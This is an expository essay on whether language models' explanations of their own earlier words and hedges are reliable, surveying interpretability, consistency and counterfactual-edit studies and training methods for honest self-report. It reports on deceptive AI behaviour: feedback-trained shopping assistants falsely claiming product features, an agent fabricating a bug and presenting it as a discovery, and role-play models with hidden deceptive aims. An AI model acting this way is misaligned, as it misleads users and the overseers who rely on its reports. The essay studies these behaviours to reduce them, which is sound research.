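In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of hedging in a model's activations. They collected factual questions that a model answered with strong hedges and others that it answered flatly. At each layer, theySubtracted the average activations for the flat answers from the average for the hedged ones, using the last token of each question. Adding multiples of the resulting direction to the activations as the model answered, as in concept injection, made Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B sound less sure, and subtracting them made the models sound more sure. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two others. This suggests that in these models a single pattern, present before the first word of the answer, controls much of how tentative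 the answer sounds.

If the pattern reflected only doubt, hedging should rise and fall with the model's uncertainty. Ji and colleagues measured that uncertainty by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the entropy across the groups. The correlation between this entropy and hedging ranged from 0.05, for Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, to 0.71, for Llama 3.1 70B on a set of trivia questions. It averaged about 0.3 for each of the three smaller models and 0.60 for the 70B model.

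The lowest figures partly reflect how the researchers measured uncertainty. A model that answers "I don't know" every time sounds very unsure, but its answers all mean the same thing, so their entropy is zero. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 percent of the PopQA questions. Ji and colleagues recognise that such refusals are appropriate and that the method causes their low entropy. The true link between hedging and doubt is therefore probably stronger than 0.05 in that case, though still far from perfect in the smaller models.

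The direction is still useful for reducing confident errors. When Ji and colleagues added it to answers that sounded surer than the entropy warranted, confident errors in Llama 3.1 8B fell from an average of 32.4 to 22.3 percent, and refusals rose from 19.1 to 27.9 percent. Random directions also reduced confident errors, but by much less.

This method could test the explanation "I was unsure". Researchers could add the hedging direction while a model writes about a claim on which it gives the same answer each time it is asked afresh, then remove the direction and ask the model why it hedged. If the model said it had been unsure, it would be giving the usual human reason for a hedge that the researchers had caused. Ji and colleagues didn't ask their models for explanations. They also used only short factual questions, and they left open how models represent uncertainty with different causes,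 such as ignorance, an incomplete question or a controversial topic. If researchers found the direction active when a model wrote "could", they would therefore know that the model was set to sound tentative, but not why.

### Whether feedback training makes wording more evasive

Training from human feedback could reward a tentative style regardless of how uncertain the model is. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama models before and after this kind of training, in which they acted as shopping assistants and were rewarded for satisfying customers. After training, the models used more weasel words, which are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "our product may help improve results in some cases". These increased by 26.8 percent in the shopping conversations, 9.9 percent in a broader set of conversations with assistants, and 9.8 percent on political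 topics.

But after training, the models disclosed their ignorance less often. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, Llama 3 8B conveyed this 62.3 percent of the time before training and 9.7 percent afterwards. The share of cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. The training had weakened the connection between the model's internal estimates of the facts and what it told the customer, while the estimates themselves had not become correspondingly worse. An assistant can include hedges such as "may" and "in some cases" in a sales pitch without disclosing that it lacks information about the feature the customer wants.

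How far this applies to commercial chatbots is uncertain, because the models were small and their training aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction in a shop. Another model did the labelling. Its labels matched the majority view of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time, but the raters often disagreed about what counted as evasive.

Liu and colleagues found that the correlation between decisiveness and confidence across sets of questions fell after further training in two model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.65 to −0.09 after the training that turned the model into an assistant. In Tulu 3 8B, it fell from 0.40 to −0.08 when the developers added training on people's preferences. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was low both before and after. A tentative style unconnected to doubt is not inevitable, because training can also be designed to improve the match between a model's wording and its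 confidence, as in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).

A model's situation affects how much it hedges, as does its training. Liang and colleagues found weasel words in 36 to 83 percent of answers to questions about political opinions, depending on the model. When they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests, its use of weasel words rose by 13.9 percent. A model that hedges because of its situation could still say afterwards that it hedged because it was unsure.

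### Checking "I was unsure"

The developer can roughly check whether the model was unsure by giving it the same facts in several new conversations and asking each time whether the copy will finish in one night. If the answers conflict, "I was unsure" describes the model's confidence correctly, although politeness or habit may still have produced the "could". If nearly all the answers agree, doubt about that claim is a poor explanation for the hedge. Agreement between repeated explanations of the hedge wouldn't show that they were correct, because a model can give the same wrong reason every time.

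An explanation that cites missing information can also be tested. The developer can go back to the point before the warning, add the number of records, and regenerate the reply several times. The missing figure probably mattered if "could be an issue" turns into "the copy will take about three nights", but probably not if the hedge stays.

The explanations "I was being cautious" and "that's just how people put it" are harder to check, because style and habit show only in how often a model hedges across many claims and topics. With enough conversations, researchers could establish that a model hedges half of the claims it is sure of, but not whether the "could" in the migration advice was one of those hedges. With an open model, they could subtract the hedging direction just before the word and see whether a flat statement became more likely. If it did, that would show that the hedge depended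 on the direction, but the direction might have been active because of doubt, politeness or the topic. No existing method can determine how much each of these causes contributed to a single "could", and chance may also have contributed if the software picks words at random.

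## What consistency across rephrasings shows

Someone who uses a chatbot through its ordinary interface can only change what they type and see whether the answer changes, because they can't read the model's activations or subtract a hedging direction. The developer can reword the question about what "scale" meant, or return to the same point in the conversation and ask it again. They can also suggest a reading that is probably wrong and see whether the model accepts it. It takes more work to change a fact in the first message and see whether the model still gives the warning.

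Repeating or rewording the question shows whether the model's explanation stays the same. The developer wants to know whether the explanation fits the warning, and can find out by changing the facts.

### Consistency without memory

An early direct test used number sequences that fit more than one rule. In the example that Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, give, the sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one rule and with 15 under another:

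4x + 3 → 7, 11, 15, 19

3x | 3 → 7, 11, 15, 15

The bar stands for an operation on the binary digits of two numbers. A model received a sequence and gave the next number. In a separate conversation, it received the same sequence and wrote the rule as a line of Python. The two answers counted as consistent if the rule produced both the sequence and the number the model gave. The prompts listed the eight types of rule in use, so the model could in principle detect that several fitted the sequence.

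| Model | Consistent | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The last column estimates how consistent a model of the same accuracy would be if it picked its number and its rule independently. Some of the inconsistent pairs were probably simply mistakes, because even when a sequence fitted only one rule, GPT-4 wrote exactly the right function just 59 percent of the time.

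The conversation about the rule included nothing from the conversation about the next number, so the models could not refer back to it. GPT-4's answers in the two conversations were still consistent about four times out of five, presumably because it tends to favour certain rules. Telling the models to choose at random when several rules fitted made little difference. A similar tendency could make a model explain "scale" the same way every time.

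The models also judged their own consistency poorly. When Bartsch and colleagues gave each model its own rule and number and asked whether the two matched, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes too often and GPT-4 answered yes too rarely. A developer may therefore learn little by asking a chatbot whether its explanation fits what it wrote earlier.

Consistent answers could also conceal rival ones. The researchers had used temperature 0, so they saw only each model's most likely answer. For text-davinci-003, the one model whose probabilities they could read, they checked whether a rival correct number was more likely than every incorrect number:

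p(rival correct number) > p(any incorrect number)

This was usually true, so the model had apparently worked out more than one continuation, and ordinary random sampling could have produced either. The equivalent test for rules succeeded at most 30 percent of the time. When asked for all the valid answers, the models listed fewer than half of them.

### Newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) ran a similar comparison in *PotARCin* on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each puzzle illustrated a hidden rule with a few pairs of coloured grids. A model wrote the rule as a program in one conversation. In other conversations, it judged whether new pairs followed the rule, made up a pair of its own, or worked backwards from a finished grid. The researchers then compared these answers with the program.

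When the program and the other answer were both correct, they agreed 99.1 percent of the time. When the program was correct but the other answer was wrong, they agreed 21.1 percent of the time. The second figure had to be low, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program, though Beger and colleagues take it as evidence that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. The overall rate is more informative. Weighting the two figures by the number of cases gives about 92 percent agreement on the public puzzles, which the models may have seen in training, and about 76 percent on 50 new ones.

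These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the puzzles weren't chosen for being ambiguous. But they suggest that newer models can be very consistent on familiar material and much less consistent on unfamiliar material.

Newer models also seem better at listing alternatives. *What Is a Clarification?* asked models for every plausible answer to an ambiguous question. On a carefully checked set of questions, GPT-5.5 scored 68 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong answers, while the small Qwen3-4B scored 23. So it may help to ask a strong model for all the readings of "scale", although the list doesn't show which reading produced the word.

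Models seldom offer such a list without being asked. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when told to check for ambiguity, but when just asked the question, they answered it directly, usually more than 95 percent of the time. The developer's model might agree that "scale" has two readings, but only if the developer asks.

### Ninety answers out of a hundred

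Suppose the developer regenerates the answer to "what did you mean by 'scale'?" 100 times, and the model says "the number of users" in 90 of them. That looks like a settled meaning. The developer then gives the transcript to another company's model, which says "the number of users" in 88 runs out of 100. The standard error of the difference, roughly how far apart two such results tend to fall by chance, is:

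√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.044

That is 4.4 percentage points, and the two models differ by only 2. Both could read the remark about 40,000 subscribers, which is enough to explain nearly all of the agreement. The 90 runs therefore can't show whether the original model remembered anything.

The 100 reruns are also not 100 independent pieces of evidence, because every rerun starts from the same state, as in Shkolnikov's test of secret choices. If the model misreads its own sentence, it will probably misread it in most of the reruns. With more reruns, the developer can estimate more precisely how often the model answers "users", but not how often it is right.

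A model's reasons may vary more than its answers do. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had models check computer-written performance reviews and career statements against rules, such as a limit of 200 words, and repeated each check. The verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time. Shergadwala also grouped matching reasons and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. For some checks that involved counting, that share was only about 19 percent. A model could decide every time that a text was short enough but give different word counts. The method was strict, treating 155 and 156 words as different reasons, but at most one of those counts can be right.

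The developer should therefore compare the reasons too. If the model always says "users" but cites Monday traffic in one run, licence limits in another and slow logins in a third, it can't be correctly reporting one specific worry each time. It wrote "scale" only once, and whatever led to that word is the same in every rerun.

### What disagreement can mean

Conflicting answers are usually more informative than consistent ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a settled meaning it can report gives conflicting answers in 5 percent of cases, and a model without one does so in 40 percent. Conflicting answers are then eight times as likely from the model without such a meaning (0.40 / 0.05), while consistent answers are only about 1.6 times as likely from the model with one (0.95 / 0.60).

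A model may give conflicting answers even if it had a settled meaning. If its activations gave the answer "users" a probability of 85 percent, random sampling would produce something else in about 15 runs out of 100. The developer can estimate the effect of sampling by repeating one wording many times before trying another. If one wording produces "users" 60 times out of 100 and another 63 times, sampling is enough to explain the difference, but counts of 95 and 20 show that the wording affects the answer.

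The wording of a question can change the model's answer for reasons unrelated to what the model meant. "Which scaling problem did you have in mind?" implies that there was one, while "did you have anything particular in mind?" does not. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compared ways of asking models which changes to a text would have changed their answers. The version that kept the chat history produced the most faithful explanations in 12 of 20 settings. Telling models to pick out the important words first made their explanations more like human ones but less faithful to their behaviour. So asking the model to list its evidence before it explains "scale" may produce a tidier but less accurate answer. In the injection experiments, models detected altered states under some wordings and not others, so a model might also recall a meaning correctly under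 one wording and guess under another.

Beger and colleagues tested whether varying the question exposes more failures than repeating it. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks. The model failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when they gave it each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2 percent when they repeated a single task five times. But most of that gap came from the task of making up a new pair. Without it, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 percent, so the advantage of varying the question may be small.

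A model may also change its answer to please the user. Suppose the developer writes, "So by 'scale' you meant the amount of data?" and the model agrees. In the choice blindness experiments, Wu found that models were more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their original preference had been weak. The model's agreement might therefore suggest that it hadn't settled on a reading, but some models give in to pressure even when their preference is clear.

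To tell these explanations apart, the developer can make three copies of the conversation and suggest that the model meant users in the first, data in the second, and something implausible, such as the size of the development team, in the third. If the model accepts all three, it is probably deferring. If it accepts users and data but not the team, it is at least checking which interpretations fit, but it doesn't hold firmly to one. If it accepts only users, the developer should run the same test on another model, because the remark about subscribers could also have led to that answer.

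### Changing the facts

All of these checks leave the warning as it was and question the model about it. A stronger check is to change the conversation that led to the warning. If "scale" meant users, removing the user numbers should change the warning. The developer could generate 30 replies to the original message and 30 to each of several edited versions, then count how many warn about scale. The results might look like this:

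| Version of the first message | Warnings about scale |
|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 |
| Without the 40,000 subscribers | 25 of 30 |
| Without the twenty years of records | 6 of 30 |

In these invented results, the records caused most of the warnings. If the model still answers that it meant the number of users, its explanation is probably wrong, no matter how often it gives the same one.

*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) applied this method to thousands of real conversations. For each one, the researchers generated 30 replies and had a second model look for unexpected behaviour. The second model then edited the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 ways, and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit.

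In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a small program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 replies contained this kind of mistake. The names "max" and "min" had apparently misled the model, because when the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies made it. Adding a comment that explained what the two numbers did helped much less, and 73 percent of replies were still wrong.

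Editing a prompt can also reveal how a model read an ambiguous phrase, without anyone having to ask it. Someone asked Gemma for a script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it wrote about the actor's secret donations to charity. When the researchers changed "Crew" to "Fans", the charity story disappeared. Gemma evidently took "gave" to mean giving money or help to particular people.

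In a case similar to the stockings experiment, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 replies, and cited the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. Rerunning the original prompt would not have revealed this effect of position.

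### Choosing the edit

An edit to the migration message can mislead too. Forty thousand subscribers probably means at least 40,000 records, so deleting that number could remove the warning whether it was about data or traffic. A better edit would keep the number and add that most subscribers log in only once a year, which reduces the expected traffic without changing the amount of data. If the warning then appears much less often, it was probably about traffic.

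The developer should also make an edit that ought not to matter, such as changing the company's name. *Would this change your answer?* found that some behaviour changed for no apparent reason, such as a character called Sarah becoming Anna after minor changes to the prompt. Its main test excluded such cases, along with edits that changed several things at once. If changing the company's name makes the warning disappear as often as deleting the subscribers does, neither result is strong evidence of what the model meant by "scale".

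An edit with no effect is hard to interpret if either of two facts alone would have led to the warning. If the developer deletes only the mention of the subscribers or only the mention of the records, the warning still appears because the other fact remains. The developer would have to remove both to see that they mattered. If the warning still appeared after that, it would look like a stock phrase.

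These experiments also show only what usually leads to the warning, and the original reply may have been an exception. A fact can lead to a warning without determining what every word in the warning means.

### Can the model predict the effect of an edit?

A model that understands what led to its reply should know which edits to the conversation would change that reply. In the August 2026 study, researchers tested this by showing models a conversation and asking them to answer yes or no to a claim, for example that renaming "max" and "min" would change how often the error occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a claim as true only if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if it had changed the rate by at most 15.

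They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on around 40,000 such claims each. They then tested both on a question the training had not targeted: whether removing a hint from the prompt would change the model's answer. Some hints gave the user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and others pointed to one answer in a multiple-choice exam. The table gives the accuracy implied by the rates of correct and incorrect "yes" answers, where guessing would score 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training, saw the same conversations.

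| Model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam answer | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam answer | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered "yes" and Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered "no", so their answers were extremely consistent but nearly useless. Training helped both, but Opus 4.8 did better in three of the four comparisons, even though it was not the model in question. On new claims from real and simulated conversations, the trained models did about as well as Opus.

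The researchers also tested whether a model predicts itself better than another model does. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about one of the two models, then repeated this for the other. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. By the logic of self-prediction, any model could have learned the same thing from those examples. *Would this change your answer?* leaves open why Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models and the same hints. The effect may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear when the behaviour is more varied.

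Free-form explanations were less reliable than yes/no answers. The researchers trained the models to explain their behaviour and name edits that would change it, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effects of edits. Because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong, they misled strong predictors, though they helped weak ones. Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations generally helped, but their models judged short, structured descriptions of patients or employees. The August study covered odd behaviour in long, untidy conversations, which are more like the developer's.

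Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of edits no better with any of three activation-reading tools than with the transcript alone. One of the tools describes activations in plain language, but the link between the edited detail and the behaviour appeared explicitly in its descriptions for only 0.6 percent of the true claims examined. For a developer who can rerun the conversation, trying the edit makes more sense than asking the model or using an activation-reading tool to predict the effect.

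### Does "the number of users" pick out one reading?

Before testing whether an explanation is true, the developer needs to know what it claims. *What Is a Clarification?* offers a formal definition that can help. Its example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", to which the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A rewritten question is a valid clarification if it meets two conditions:

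- Uniqueness: it has exactly one correct answer, so p(answer | clarification) = 1. The probability here is that of an ideal, fully informed source, not the model's own.
- Faithfulness: that answer is also a correct answer to the original question. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer, but it isn't about the snake.

Under a further rule, called answer equivalence, two clarifications count as the same if they lead to the same answer, however different their wording.

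The developer needs to know whether the warning means they should prepare for heavy traffic or a slow copy. By this definition, "I meant the number of users" fails uniqueness, even though it seems to point to traffic. It could refer to the number of people logged in at once, which calls for a traffic test, or to the number of accounts to copy, which calls for a longer copying window, so the developer still has the same choice to make. "The number of people logged in at the same time" would pass, and so would "peak traffic", which counts as the same clarification because it calls for the same preparation.

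The researchers turned the definition into a test that the developer can adapt. They had a model propose an answer to an ambiguous question, write a clarification for that answer, and then answer the clarified question several times:

recovery rate = matching answers / all fresh answers

They kept the proposed answer only if it was the most common one and its recovery rate reached a set threshold. This removed many wrong answers and usually few right ones, and it helped smaller models most. The developer could replace "scale" in the warning with "the number of users", start several new chats, and ask in each one what to prepare for. If some replies recommend a traffic test and others a longer copying window, the explanation is still ambiguous, at least for that model.

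The researchers acknowledge that a model can also pass this test by repeating the same factual error every time. And the definition concerns which readings a sentence allows, not which one its author had in mind. "The number of people logged in at the same time" and "the number of gigabytes to copy" could both pass as readings of the same warning, so passing doesn't show that the model meant either.

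## Training models to admit vagueness

Few people will regenerate a reply 30 times to find out what a chatbot meant by one word. It would be easier if the model told them that its wording could be read two ways, or if it had written a clearer sentence to begin with. AI companies can try to train models to do both, and some publish documents that describe how honest they want their models to be, including when the models talk about themselves.

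### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says Claude should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also counts "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers" as cowardice when Claude gives them to avoid controversy or placate someone. "Mostly fine" would break that rule if the model expected half the records to fail and used the phrase to placate the developer. The phrase would be honest if the model had no better estimate.

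The constitution's honesty section has no specific rule about explaining earlier words, but some of its general rules apply. For example, Claude should not lie about itself or its reasoning, or try to create false impressions of itself. These rules are mainly about deliberate deception. A model that confabulates "I was thinking of the number of users" may have nothing in its internal state that marks the claim as false, so it wouldn't be lying in the ordinary sense. The rule about confidence fits better, because the sentence conveys certainty about a past state that the model may be unable to check.

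OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That general requirement covers a statement like "I meant the number of users", but it doesn't single out a model's claims about what it meant. The update also added guidance on earlier conversations and memories, but Newsroom America describes this as guidance on how models should work out what people want, not on how they should explain themselves.

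According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model following the Spec should cover all the possibilities in a user's ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification when it needs to. The developer would benefit if models treated their own ambiguous sentences the same way.

Neither company promises that training has made its models behave as it wants. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

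### Matching hedges to confidence

The most direct way to make hedges informative is to train a model on examples in which they match its own confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which creates these examples in five steps:

1. Sample an answer to a question from the model.
2. Split the answer into claims.
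3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim, as the share of its other answers that don't contradict it.
4. Add a hedge that matches this confidence.
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers took the hedges from earlier studies of how people interpret such words. These are the ones for confidence above 0.4:

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely |
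| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely |
| Above 0.90 | Certain |

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and compared each answer with the other nine. If three of the nine contradict an answer, the model's confidence in it is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67, and the answer is hedged with "likely". In one version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence. In a version that needed less compute, a template added a short sentence such as "It is likely."

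Training on these examples should change how the model expresses its answers without changing the answers themselves. Suppose a model names Elmo in half of its answers to "Who pushed Big Bird?" The training examples also name Elmo half the time, but now call this "possible". In symbols, if p is the original model's distribution of answers and f is the procedure that adds the hedges, training looks for a new model q that minimises:

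KL(distribution of f(answer), with answers drawn from p ‖ q)

This is smallest when q produces hedged answers as often as the procedure does. The new model therefore learns to choose a hedge in a single reply, without sampling ten answers first.

The researchers trained three open models and measured how well their hedges matched their confidence, using the faithfulness score averaged over levels of confidence:

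| Model | Before training | Told to express uncertainty | Trained, hedge in the sentence | Trained, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The larger OLMo model did almost as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on, scoring 0.76 and 0.77 with the hedge in the sentence. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the version of the method.

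The trained model varied its wording, although a model that called every answer "possible" would score about as well. It said it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*. The second answer is faithful but strange, since the model offers a name and rejects it in the same sentence. Most people would probably prefer "I don't know". The training also can't make a model's answers correct. If a model gives the same false answer every time, it will learn to call that answer certain.

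For the developer, this training could teach the model to write "very likely" instead of "could" if the model nearly always predicts trouble. It would not clarify "scale", because the method detects contradictions between answers, and a warning about users doesn't contradict a warning about data.

The training also applies only to new hedges and never asks a model to explain one it wrote earlier. It could still make such explanations more accurate as a side effect. If the model's hedges depend more on doubt, "I was unsure" will be true more often, even if the model says it only because people usually do.

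### Listing the readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to list the readings of an ambiguous request with an answer to each. In one of their examples, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs a different database query. The model could give up to five readings in one reply, so the user didn't have to answer a clarifying question first.

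The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the scores they get. Saparina and Lapata scored ambiguous and clear requests differently:

score for an ambiguous request = correct answers found / all correct answers

score for a clear request = correct answers found / all answers given

In another example, a passage describes the history of Silesia and someone asks which "other state" ruled it. Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire are each correct on some reading of the question. A model that finds two of them scores 2/3. If a request is clear and the model gives the right answer plus three unnecessary ones, it scores 1/4. Scoring matches each of the model's answers to at most one correct answer, so repeating an answer adds nothing. For questions about a passage, an answer could also get partial credit for using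 some of the right words.

The score for clear requests is essential because, with only the score for ambiguous ones, the model could have given five readings every time without penalty. The data contained far more clear requests than ambiguous ones. The questions about passages, for instance, included 5,727 clear and 741 ambiguous examples. So the researchers repeated the ambiguous ones until there were three for every clear one.

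The trained model found more of the valid answers than the comparison methods did. Human judges also confirmed that the readings it listed made sense and explained the answers. This is encouraging because training scored only the answers, not the readings. Collecting the data therefore takes fairly little work, since people who read a request differently give different answers without having to explain their readings.

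Saparina and Lapata trained the model on what users wrote, so the method also affects only future replies. To apply it to past wording, a company could use the model's own earlier sentences as the ambiguous input. A model trained this way might answer the developer's question by explaining that "scale" could refer to users, which calls for a traffic test, or to data, which calls for a trial copy. That reply would be useful, but it would score well for covering the sentence's possible readings, regardless of which one, if any, led the model to write the word.

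The same skill would be more useful before the model answers. If the model checked its draft for words with two readings, it could write "the number of users or the volume of records could be an issue", and the developer would have no reason to ask what it meant.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, in which Anthropic has tried to change what a model does by training how it would answer if someone interrupted it with a question, though nobody will. The method relies on the finding that a model reasons partly with representations of words it could say. If so, training it to mention honesty when interrupted might also bring honesty into its processing even without the interruption.

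The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each of 10,000 tasks up to a random point, then inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer without them. The training covered only these answers, not the work before them.

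In the tests, the researchers never interrupted the model. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, created one itself and passed it off as a discovery. The model had to write a short progress report as that agent. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting what happened) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused and told the user about the aim.

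The researchers also checked whether the training worked as they expected. Using the Jacobian lens, they found that words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active before the model began its report. When they suppressed 176 such words, the trained model's dishonesty score rose back to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. Suppression had a weaker effect in the role-playing test, where the trained model's score rose only to 0.23, so other changes must have contributed there.

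The test with the invented bug comes closer to the developer's question than the other training methods, because the model had to report on something in its own past. But the transcript showed how the agent had created the bug, so a model could learn to admit this just by reading carefully and choosing to be candid. The developer's question about "scale" is harder to answer, because the transcript doesn't show what the model meant by the word.

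A company could adapt the method to vague wording by stopping a model just before it writes a warning and asking exactly what could go wrong. Nobody has tested this on ambiguous words. If it worked as the honesty training did, the model might settle on a risk before writing and choose a more precise word, which would also give it a definite meaning to report afterwards. Its reports would then improve because it had definite meanings more often, but it might still be no better at recognising when it had none.

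### Rewarding admissions

Models sometimes detect a problem with their own words but don't mention it. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then prefilled its answer with the option it had not preferred. The lens showed a strong "BUT" right after the choice, yet the model argued for the prefilled option in 88 percent of cases and never switched to its preferred one. When the prefill contained a factual error or attributed an obviously wrong preference to someone else, the model argued for it only 3 percent of the time.

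So there may be something for training to bring out. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li mentions recent papers that train models to "confess" their shortcomings or hidden objectives. OpenAI's version rewards the model for honesty in a separate report. Keeping this reward separate from the one for the main answer makes sense, because penalizing the main answer when the model admits a fault gives it an incentive to hide faults.

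Someone still has to decide whether the report is honest. With an invented bug, a judge can compare the report with the transcript, but if a model says it hadn't settled on a meaning for "scale", the transcript contains nothing to compare that with. A company might be tempted to reward the admission anyway because it thinks models admit such things too rarely.

Suppose there are 100 test cases, and the model had not settled on a meaning in 40 of them. The table compares three ways a model could answer. A model that always names a reading picks the one that best fits the text, and is right in 45 of the 60 cases where the meaning was settled.

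| Model's answers | Marks if every admission counts | Marks if only correct reports count |
|---|---|---|
| Always "I was vague" | 100 | 40 |
| Always names the likeliest reading | 0 | 45 |
| Always reports correctly | 40 | 100 |

Under the simple rule, a model that says "I was vague" every time gets full marks, while a perfectly accurate one gets only 40. Training with this rule would teach the model to stop naming readings. The developer would get the same admission after every question, even when the model could have answered correctly, and would learn nothing from it.

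Scoring against the truth fixes the ranking, but a model that can't tell the cases apart would still have to bluff one way or the other. A better rule lets it state a probability that it had not settled on a reading:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − truth)²

Here truth is 1 if the model's intention was unsettled and 0 if it was settled. Suppose 40 percent of cases are unsettled. A model that always says it is certain its intention was unsettled scores 0.40 on average, and one that always denies it scores 0.60. A model that knows the 40 percent rate but can't tell which cases are unsettled does best by always answering "40 percent", which scores 0.76. Only a model that can tell the cases apart does better. The rule therefore rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know, as long as that is true.

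### Conversations in which the truth is known

Both of the better rules require researchers to know the truth. They don't know it for ordinary conversations, but they could create conversations in which they do. The following design is only an illustration.

The researchers would start with messages that leave a word open to two readings. For example, if a message mentions both 40,000 subscribers and twenty years of records, a warning about "scale" could refer to users or data. The researchers would make several versions of each conversation, all containing the same warning. A hidden instruction before the warning would specify that "scale" refers to users in 30 percent of the versions, specify data in another 30 percent, and concern something irrelevant in the remaining 40 percent. After the model had processed the warning, the software would delete the instruction and its keys and values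 but keep the ones computed for the warning.

When the model then had to explain "scale", the visible text would be the same in every version. A reader with only the text could score at most 40 percent, by always answering that the model had not settled on a reading. To score higher, the model would have to use what remained of its earlier state.

The irrelevant instructions prevent a shortcut. Without them, the model could learn to treat any trace of a deleted instruction as a sign that it had a settled meaning. It would then be detecting the researchers' interference, much as some models detect an injected concept and then guess what it is.

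The open cases would need checking too, because a model given an irrelevant instruction might still settle on users by itself. The researchers could keep only the cases in which the model gave mixed answers when asked repeatedly right after the warning and a probe found neither reading in its activations. Some mistakes would remain, because a probe can miss a meaning that the model represents in an unusual way, and the model might ignore the instruction in the planted cases.

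Li, who worked on training models to explain their own computations, points out that such training changes the model, so explanations that were correct at the start can become wrong. In this design, an instruction that produced a clear "data" meaning at first might stop doing so halfway through training. The researchers would have to recheck the states periodically and correct the labels. Limiting how far the model's behaviour changes, as Guo and colleagues did, might reduce this problem.

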